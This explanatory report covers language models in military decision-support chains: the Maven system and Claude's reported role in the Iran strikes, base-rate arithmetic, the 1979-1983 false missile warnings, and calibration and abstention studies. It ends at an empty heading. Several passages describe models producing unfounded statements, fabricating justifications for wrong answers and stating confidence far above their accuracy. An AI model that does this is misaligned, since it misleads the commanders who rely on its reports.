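# Language models that recommend military responses to alerts: evidence, safeguards and human review

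## How an alert becomes a recommendation and then a decision

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision by giving them information or recommendations. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, to flag a fast aircraft on a radar screen or to match tankers to the aircraft that need fuel. In the mid-2020s, some armed forces began adding language models to these systems. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces its answer word by word from the text it receives. It can turn messages, reports and sensor readings into a written assessment of the situation, with a list of options for the commander.

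The setting is command and control, the military's term for finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and sending orders to the people who will carry them out. An alert is a warning from a machine or a person that something may need a response. A course of action is one possible plan for dealing with the situation, and the recommendation is the response, or ranked set of responses, that the system proposes.

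### One alert, from the radar to the log

Suppose a frigate is patrolling near a busy strait. At 02:14 its radar picks up an aircraft 60 nautical miles away, descending and flying straight towards the ship at 420 knots. At that speed it will reach the ship in about eight and a half minutes.

The radar returns go into tracking software, which works out the aircraft's position, height, speed and course and automatically queries its transponder, the device that identifies it. The software gets no reply, so it produces a short record, called a track, flagged as unknown and approaching. A lookout or a neighbouring ship could have raised the same alert by voice. Either way, the alert contains very little information. It doesn't explain why there was no reply, and an airliner with a broken transponder would look the same.

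Software then uses the track to search for documents and data that may bear on it, such as airline schedules, the map of civil air corridors, the positions of friendly aircraft, recent intelligence on nearby airfields, and the standing orders on when the ship may use force. People used to do most of this by hand. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank on the Pentagon's main intelligence and targeting platform, describes analysts consulting several disconnected systems and even carrying printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Maven project, told an interviewer that gathering data had taken 97 per cent of the working time and left 3 per cent for analysis. By 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data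 sources. Automating the search saves time, but if it misses the one schedule that lists the flight, no later step will restore it.

The language model then receives the bundle, converted to text, with an instruction such as "assess this track and propose responses". Its output might say that the aircraft is probably a civilian airliner with a transponder fault, or, less likely, a military aircraft testing the ship's reactions. It might then rank three responses: call the aircraft on the emergency frequency, send a fighter to look at it, or bring the crew to action stations. The model will describe the aircraft's arrival time and its pilot's intention in the same even prose, although only the arrival time can be calculated. In its study of AI decision support, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions from physical laws, which rest on good models, from predictions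 about people, which lack both accurate models and direct observations. CSET lists the question "What will the enemy do?" under irreducible uncertainty.

The next step is human review, in which a watch officer examines the recommendation before anything happens. Besides the recommendation, she has the evidence behind it, the radar picture, and anything she knows that isn't in a database, such as that the same airline had a similar fault last week. The decision is hers, and she can accept, amend or refuse the recommendation or ask for more information. She may also rely on the advice more than its reliability warrants, a habit that researchers call automation bias.

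An order turns the decision into an instruction to someone in particular: the radio operator calls the aircraft, or a controller sends the fighter. In older arrangements this meant moving to another console. The Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, show a user selecting a target that the software has detected, comparing the available strike aircraft by time, distance and fuel, ordering the strike and then watching its effects, all in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously taken "about eight or nine systems". (Ranking aircraft by distance and fuel is ordinary calculation, by the way, and needs no language model. "The AI recommended it" can mean very different things.)

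The last step is the record, which should include the track, the documents that the search returned, the exact text of the recommendation, the model version, what the officer changed and when she gave the order. The exact text matters because a language model can produce different wording, and sometimes a different answer, from the same input, so an investigator cannot rely on rerunning the model to recover it. Software has also begun to draft the reports. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says that a "Spot Report Agent" built for the White House's World Cup task force cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

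Official descriptions of chains like this one often refer to a human *in* the loop or a human *on* the loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself but a person supervises and can stop it, as when a ship's close-range gun, switched to automatic, fires at an incoming missile while an operator watches. A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition. Being "in the loop" means that a person must approve the action, but it doesn't specify how much time or evidence they have, so it covers both an officer who clears forty recommendations an hour and one who spends an hour on a single case.

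### Why the prose can be wrong

The alert on the frigate came from software that raises a flag whenever a predefined condition holds (no transponder reply, closing course, inside 60 miles). The same input always gives the same result, and an engineer can point to the line of code that triggered the alert. Such software fails because it is crude and cannot take account of anything its writers left out.

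Developers train image-recognition software on many labelled pictures of, say, missile launchers, and it learns to mark similar shapes in new pictures. Maven draws a yellow box around each one it finds in live satellite or drone video. It gives only a label and a location, which an analyst can compare with the picture still on the screen.

A language model has a much wider range because it is trained on more varied text, including web pages, books and computer code. To write an answer, it calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment) is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until likely continuations resemble the training text, then adjust them further towards answers that people rate as helpful. Those numbers come to encode plenty of knowledge as a by-product,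 but no step in generating a sentence checks whether it is true. Even if the bundle on the frigate contains no matching flight, "the track is consistent with a scheduled cargo service" is still a very natural continuation in an assessment of this kind. A fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources is called a hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model documents to answer from, provides better material but doesn't change how the model generates text.

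How often language models hallucinate depends heavily on the task. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 test on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. Vendors have since replaced those models, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to current systems. The width of the range is more useful than the rates themselves, because it shows that a good score on one kind of question is a poor guide to performance on another. CSET warns that language models can also fabricate justifications for a wrong answer and make users more willing to accept it.

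Militaries use language models mostly because commanders and analysts work in words. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. CSIS takes this from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, along with an anonymous official's estimate that language models speed up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The estimate has no published method.

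### Maven, and what Claude did in it

More is public about the Maven Smart System than about any other fielded system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to its surveillance video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. Maven began with image recognition and later added language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a software layer that lets users ask questions about their own documents, set up interactive assistants and build small functions without programming.

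James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference, Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, and officials said the system processes about 6 million pages of text per day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An earlier assessment found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. These figures all measure output, and none is an error rate.

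Officials have been much less specific about the language model. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "advanced AI tools" were shortening processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) quotes him telling a Pentagon briefing in April that "humans are always in the loop in this process".

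That the model inside Maven was Claude, made by the company Anthropic, is nevertheless on the record. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. And in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models, which amounts to saying that it had been on them. What Claude did during the war is a matter of press reports, and they disagree:

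- The Washington Post's unnamed sources, as summarised in Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, said that Maven and Claude together turned planning that used to take weeks into something close to real time. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
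- Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) regards Claude as an add-on. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, it argues, and Claude did not itself recommend targets but helped to coordinate the other modules, rather like a sophisticated interface.
- The BBC's sources, in a report which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, said that staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

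The accounts are partly compatible, because a model that sorts reports and drafts the one-page brief influences what gets struck even if another module put the target on the list. Whether Claude also nominated targets is still unclear.

Sources also disagree about the end date. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had made the switch "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC's sources said Claude was still embedded in Maven in the last days of September. On 5 October the department stated that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, following a dispute over the company's limits on military use. When asked on television in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered more narrowly, "Not for sort of war activities", as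 quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By Michael's account, Maven still had language models at the end of the year, but they came from other companies.

Officials and reporters mostly describe Maven being used for planned targeting, which takes longer than the frigate's eight minutes and involves more people. Defense One, following The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes the sequence. A commander asks for options; intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike; a specialist matches weapons to targets; a lawyer advises on consequences; planners turn the database into a war plan; and the operations staff issue the orders. Maven shortens at least some of these stages. The same article discusses the Tomahawk missile that killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation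 found that the building had belonged to a neighbouring military base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that targets were being produced faster than they were being checked. If its account is right, the fatal error was an outdated database entry. Such errors enter at the gathering step and would mislead both a language model and a human planner.

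The closest public example of an alert leading to a recommended response comes from a vendor. In March 2026, Palantir described a system in which drone sensor detections pass through Maven to an AI agent, which recommends possible next steps. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action, but the scenario was hypothetical. Neither example shows how often military units work this way.

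Officials give the most detail about more modest uses. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small tools inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war. One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect basing or overflight rights. Another gave the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that all of this comes from one official's interview with one outlet.

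### GenAI.mil, missile defence and other countries

GenAI.mil, a Pentagon web portal that opened in December 2025, has far more users and is much further removed from any weapon. It offers commercial language models to a workforce of more than 3 million. Google's Gemini came first, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon describes ChatGPT's role there as document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites a senior official for that figure, which covers a week in September. An alert about an aircraft would not normally pass through the portal, but a planning document drafted on it could well reach a commander.

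ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon gave the office behind both systems that new name in November 2026, after a presidential order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for official material on either system will need the new names.

Missile defence allows the least time for a decision. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. They are describing plans for a system still in development. "AI" here could mean software that merges radar tracks or assigns interceptors, so the statement does not establish that Golden Dome will use a language model.

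CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that the alliance itself acquired the system in March 2025. Neither source establishes which language model, if any, the NATO version contains, so we can't assume that this version matches the American one.

Less is publicly known about other countries. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, names China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting work. It also notes that commentators compared the Iran strikes with Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza. Such targeting software may use only image recognition and database matching, or it may also include a language model. The label "AI" covers both, so whether those four countries and Israel use a language model between alert and decision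 should count as unknown.

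## False alarms, base rates and stated confidence

An alert warning of an attack is probably false, even when the detector is excellent, because real attacks are far rarer than the harmless events that look like them. This is true whatever software processes the alert before someone makes a decision. An alert is very hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the proportion of all cases examined in which the event really occurs.

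### One real attack per hundred alerts

Suppose a sensor examines 10,000 events, one of which is a real attack. It flags 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless events. It will almost certainly flag the attack, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless events. The operators will see about 101 alerts, of which one is real.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

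P(real | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Although the sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks, 99 per cent of its alerts are false. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent barely changes this. Cutting the share of harmless events it flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about one alert in eleven real, but a less sensitive sensor will usually miss more attacks.

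The calculation is easier in odds. Before the alert, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alert is 99 times as likely if the attack is real (0.99 divided by 0.01), so it raises the odds to 1 to 101, a probability of about 1 per cent. If a crisis raises the base rate to one attack in 100 events, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same alert from the same sensor makes them even, a probability of 50 per cent.

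Two senators investigated the American missile warning system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, one level up, which bring in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next level brings in the president, and no such conference had ever met.

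None of the four alerts was caused by an attack. The causes were a falling rocket body, simulated data on a live system, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. In the training launch, sensors correctly detected four missiles fired from submarines, so an alert can be a false alarm even when the missiles are real.

### What a second sensor adds

A second alert, from an independent sensor of the same quality, multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99 again and raises the probability to about 49.5 per cent. A third raises it to 99 per cent. If the second sensor shows nothing, when it would have caught 99 per cent of real attacks, the odds are divided by 99 and the probability drops back to one in 10,000.

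All of this depends on the sensors being independent, which means that harmless events that fool one sensor are no more likely than other harmless events to fool the second. If a patch of cloud that fools the first sensor has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the second, the second alert only doubles the odds that the alarm is real, and the probability stays just under 2 per cent. The American system therefore paired satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, with radars, which track a solid object. Hart and Goldwater call this pairing a critical design feature.

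A language model that reads the first sensor's track and agrees with it has added no second sensor, since it has no other view of the aircraft. (Nor does a single report become two sources by reaching the commander along two routes.)

### When a small probability is enough to act

A 1 per cent chance of attack can still justify doing something. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_f the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_m the cost of missing a real threat, with both costs measured against having chosen correctly. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_f on average, and holding back costs p × C_m. Acting is the cheaper choice when

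p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

Each possible response has its own threshold for how probable an attack must be. In the previous section's example, an unidentified aircraft is approaching a frigate. Suppose the watch officer thinks that failing to challenge a real attacker is 1,000 times as bad as making a needless radio call. Her threshold for calling is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so she calls if the probability of an attack is 1 per cent. To shoot, she needs a probability above 50 per cent if she counts the loss of an airliner as equal to the loss of the ship, and above 80 per cent if she counts it as four times as bad.

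Hart and Goldwater defended the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, on much the same grounds. During the false alarms of June 1980, SAC had sent crews to start their aircraft's engines. Hart and Goldwater called this "prudent" because the bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting the engines did not send anybody on a mission. But the harm from a false alarm also depends on how the other side reacts. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on these incidents, reports that journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, and an official would not promise that they wouldn't.

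C_f and C_m depend on the mission, the law, relations with the other country and how much one group of lives weighs against another. The commander answers for that judgment, and no sensor can make it. A language model will produce both numbers if asked, but it generates them the way it generates any other text. Even a bare recommendation to fire depends on some ratio of C_f to C_m, which the officer can't see. If the system reports the probability and the evidence separately, she can at least apply her own ratio.

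Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it. They admitted that there had been little formal study of the question, although nobody they spoke to disagreed.

### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software that simulated an attack had fed the live display, and NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

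Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were coming and then, in a second call, that there were 2,200. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive says he was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that the other warning systems showed no launches. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, dates this call to 3 June 1980 instead. Another of the group's accounts says the satellite data took six minutes to show that the alarm was false.

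Officers were sceptical because tensions with Moscow were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In Bayesian terms, they started with a low prior probability of an attack. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations that autumn as already strained. Two informed observers could therefore have started with quite different priors that month, and no instrument would have shown which was right.

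On 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. A faulty chip was putting 2s in place of zeros in the messages that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, for three reasons that Hart and Goldwater list:

- the satellites and radars had detected nothing;
- the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce;
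- the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile can take less, so the officers had time for these checks, but not much. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault while looking for it, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, as its duty officer was instructed to do on any indication of attack. The Air Force changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed. NORAD also gained a display of the data it was transmitting, which it previously couldn't see.

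The senators also worried about the opposite error, that the controllers might not have recognised a real attack in time if stray data had come just before it.

The 1983 false alarm offers the closest parallel to a modern confidence score. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet early-warning centre under Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received reports of one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he was suspicious because it was so clear. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. He reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed, he knew he had been right.

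The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the American missile field and the sun had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the infrared sensor. If so, passing 28 checks was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the checks all relied on the same misleading light. Petrov also reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. This is a likelihood argument, because a real attack would probably involve more than five launches. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle, which would provide a more independent check.

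Petrov later said there had been a 50–50 chance that the alert was real. If he meant that literally, the threshold formula supports his decision not to report an attack only if he thought a false report would be at least as bad as a missed attack. It is unclear what a report of an attack from him would have led to, because Forden and colleagues could not establish who held launch authority at the time.

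### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Petrov's computer rated its confidence in the alert as "highest", but no record of past alerts supported that rating. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. For example, 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives 80 per cent confidence are true.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals the success rate in every band.

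A recent example comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They discarded 13, mostly because the conjecture had already been solved or was badly stated. The model then tried the other 87.

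| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 points |

The weighted average of the last column is 51.3 points, an ECE of 0.513. The model's scores implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Still, a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An officer with forty alerts and time for ten could therefore use scores like these to decide which to open first, but could not put them into the threshold formula, because they overstate the probability of being right.

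It would be a mistake to apply the 51 points to military alerts, because the model chose its own problems, kept none that it rated below 50 per cent, and was forecasting its success at research mathematics, which is an unusual task. Models' stated confidence is more accurate on ordinary questions, though uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and says "25 per cent" each time would be expected to score 0.1875.

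Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the blind guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly recent model, came last at 0.367. More computation did not reliably help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on low reasoning, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high.

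ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is thin, because the two leaders tie to three decimal places. The five models below the baseline are better evidence that a capable model can be badly wrong about its own reliability. Their makers have since released newer models, so a buyer would have to test the version on offer.

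A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though it gives its right and wrong answers the same score. In the worked example above, software that assigned "1 per cent" to every alert would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help the officer decide which alert to worry about.

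Developers can correct miscalibrated scores afterwards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods, including histogram binning, which replaces the scores in each band with the success rate observed there. Applied to the mathematics results, it would change a stated 85 per cent to 37.5 per cent. But this method requires past cases with known outcomes, and missile warning has thousands of false alarms and no attacks. Exercises could supply simulated attacks, but they have the wrong base rate. If half the events in an exercise are attacks, the correct score for an alert from the sensor in the worked example is 99 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in peacetime.

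War may also change the events themselves. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Their example is models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic arrived in 2020. Calibration measured in peacetime could likewise become unreliable in the first week of a war, when the officer most needs it.

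### What abstention costs

A system can also abstain, or decline to make a recommendation, when its evidence is too weak. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for when a classifier should refuse a case by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of refusing.

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for reporting both, because a single score hides the trade-off between them. A model that refuses every question has an overall accuracy of 0%, because abstentions count as wrong answers, and a hallucination rate of 0%, because they count as right ones.

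Abstention lowers error in the published tests, but sometimes leaves most questions unanswered. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) cites an older study of questions about images in which holding errors to 1 per cent meant answering under 7.5 per cent of the questions. A selector trained for the purpose raised that only to about 15.6 per cent. In the mathematics tests, if GPT-5.6 had declined every conjecture it rated below 75 per cent, it would have tried 17 of the 87. Its failure rate would have dropped from 90 to 76 per cent, but it would have lost five of its nine solutions.

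Simply telling a model to abstain can work when the evidence is plainly missing. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction stopped two GPT-4o models from answering questions they should have declined, but it also made them refuse 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 items, and the models are old.

Models can also be trained to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), ffrench-Constant and colleagues explain that if a wrong answer and a refusal earn the same score, a model guesses because a guess can only help. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to choose between answering and abstaining. On a set of trivia questions, it answered more and erred less than the same model with a calibrated confidence filter, though they do not claim that it would abstain reliably on other datasets. They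 also cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, showing that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

On the frigate, the aircraft is eight and a half minutes away. If the system takes two minutes to decline, the officer has six and a half left to do the work herself. The cases it declines are also likely to be the unusual ones, where she would most want help. So it has to decline early, and it has to pass on the alert and whatever the search found, because she might mistake a blank panel for an all-clear.

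### The request for "confidence-scored alerts"

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", software that would combine radar, video, satellite images and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times, the output should include "confidence-scored alerts" fit for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Contractors should also show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems.

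The published account gives a figure for the delay but does not define confidence or give a calibration target. A score of 0.9 could be the raw output of an image classifier, a number that a language model wrote when prompted, or the share of past alerts with that score that proved real. Only the last kind belongs in the threshold formula, and even then the officer has to know what counted as "real". In March 1980, for example, a score of 0.99 would have been right for "missile launch" but badly wrong for "attack on North America".

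She would also need the base rate behind the score, the number of past cases it rests on, and the sensors that contributed, so that she doesn't count one satellite twice. A number alone may do harm because of how people react to confidence labels, which the section on automation bias discusses. It takes roughly a thousand alerts with known outcomes to tell whether the true rate behind a score is 1 per cent or 2 per cent. A vendor could collect that many for satellites passing close to one another, but not for missile attacks, so an accurate display would mark missile-attack scores as untested.

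Analysts, supervisors and automatic systems would all receive the same score but use it differently. An analyst can weigh a score of 0.9 against the radar picture and her own view of how bad each kind of error would be. In an automated workflow, somebody must set the trigger in advance, and whoever sets it at 0.9 has decided, by the threshold formula, that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack.

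## How good the recommended responses are, and whether they lean towards force

An officer who decides that an alert deserves a response usually chooses one from a short list that someone else has prepared. Military staffs wrote such lists long before they had computers. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the work into four steps: the staff establish what the mission requires and what limits it, develop feasible courses of action, and compare them through wargames and risk assessments, and then the commander chooses one. The plans depend heavily on a forecast of what the enemy will do, so a bad forecast can ruin an otherwise sound plan.

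### How software produces a ranked list

The US Air Force has broken this work into small functions and asks companies to write a separate program for each. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official account of a 2026 experiment, describes three of them:

- One program recommends what actions the crew could take against a target.
- A "match effector" program ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action.
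- A third takes each pairing in turn and adds the support it needs, such as refuelling or reconnaissance, to make a full course of action.

At each step the software has to discard options that break a constraint. Suppose the crew of the frigate in the earlier example wants a fighter to look at the unidentified aircraft, which is 60 nautical miles away and approaching at 7 miles a minute. A fighter on patrol 40 miles away on the far side of the ship, flying at 10 miles a minute, would meet the aircraft in just under six minutes, about 19 miles from the ship, which is soon enough. But the fighter needs 590 kg of fuel to fly out, 1,200 kg to fly home and 800 kg in reserve when it lands. That totals 2,590 kg, and the fighter has only 2,500 kg, so the software must drop the option or find a tanker.

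Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may act, are harder to express as calculations. Software can check whether a flight path crosses a border or whether the watch officer has the authority to order a particular response, but it can't calculate whether the pilot has shown hostile intent.

The remaining options then need to be ranked. Suppose the software scores each from 0 to 10 on speed and on how much the ship's crew would learn. The radio call gets 9 and 3, and the fighter (with its tanker) gets 4 and 9. If both scores count equally, the fighter ranks first, 13 to 12. If speed counts double, the radio call ranks first, 21 to 17. The ranking for the same facts therefore depends on a weight that somebody chose, and the officer should be able to see that weight.

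Ordinary planning software, with its fixed and testable rules, does this kind of calculation well. A language model is more useful before and after the calculation, where the material is text. It can turn the commander's intent and the standing orders into limits for the software to check, and it can write up the result. Park and colleagues use one to interpret the operation plan during mission analysis. The translation into limits is the weak point, because if the model turns "stay 12 miles off the coast" into 2 miles, the planning software will enforce the wrong limit.

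A language model can also write a ranked list in a single step, without calculating the ranking. The list may look identical to one from planning software. Outsiders often can't tell which method a military system uses, and Park and colleagues complain that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature such systems are.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published some results from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool, and military crews then try it in a simulated battle. At the first sprint, in April 2025, the teams built "agentic AI" tools (software that carries out several steps by itself). The Air Force said the tools made staff seven times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’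 in Air Force experiment*.

DASH-2 took place that summer and covered matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one in-house team took part. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company, far more than a crew could review. Henley describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no figure for the humans.

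Major General Robert Claude, who is on the team that runs the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the tools had produced 10 options in about eight seconds while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold, counting every option whether or not it would work. His account doesn't contradict the official one, since the humans' plans may have been just as faulty.

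He gave one example of a fault, in which a tool paired a target with a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for the cloudy sky. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* treats this as a hallucination, but as he described it, the tool had missed a constraint rather than invented anything. The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the fault, because a programmer can add a rule about clouds and infrared sensors, and test it. Henley mentions a case in which a single adjustment to an algorithm was projected to raise the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The fault there sounds much more like a missing rule than a language model making things up.

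Missed constraints are also harder for reviewers to spot than absurd errors such as sending tanks on an air mission, because it takes an expert to notice, for example, that a plan uses the wrong sensor for the weather.

### 97 per cent against 48

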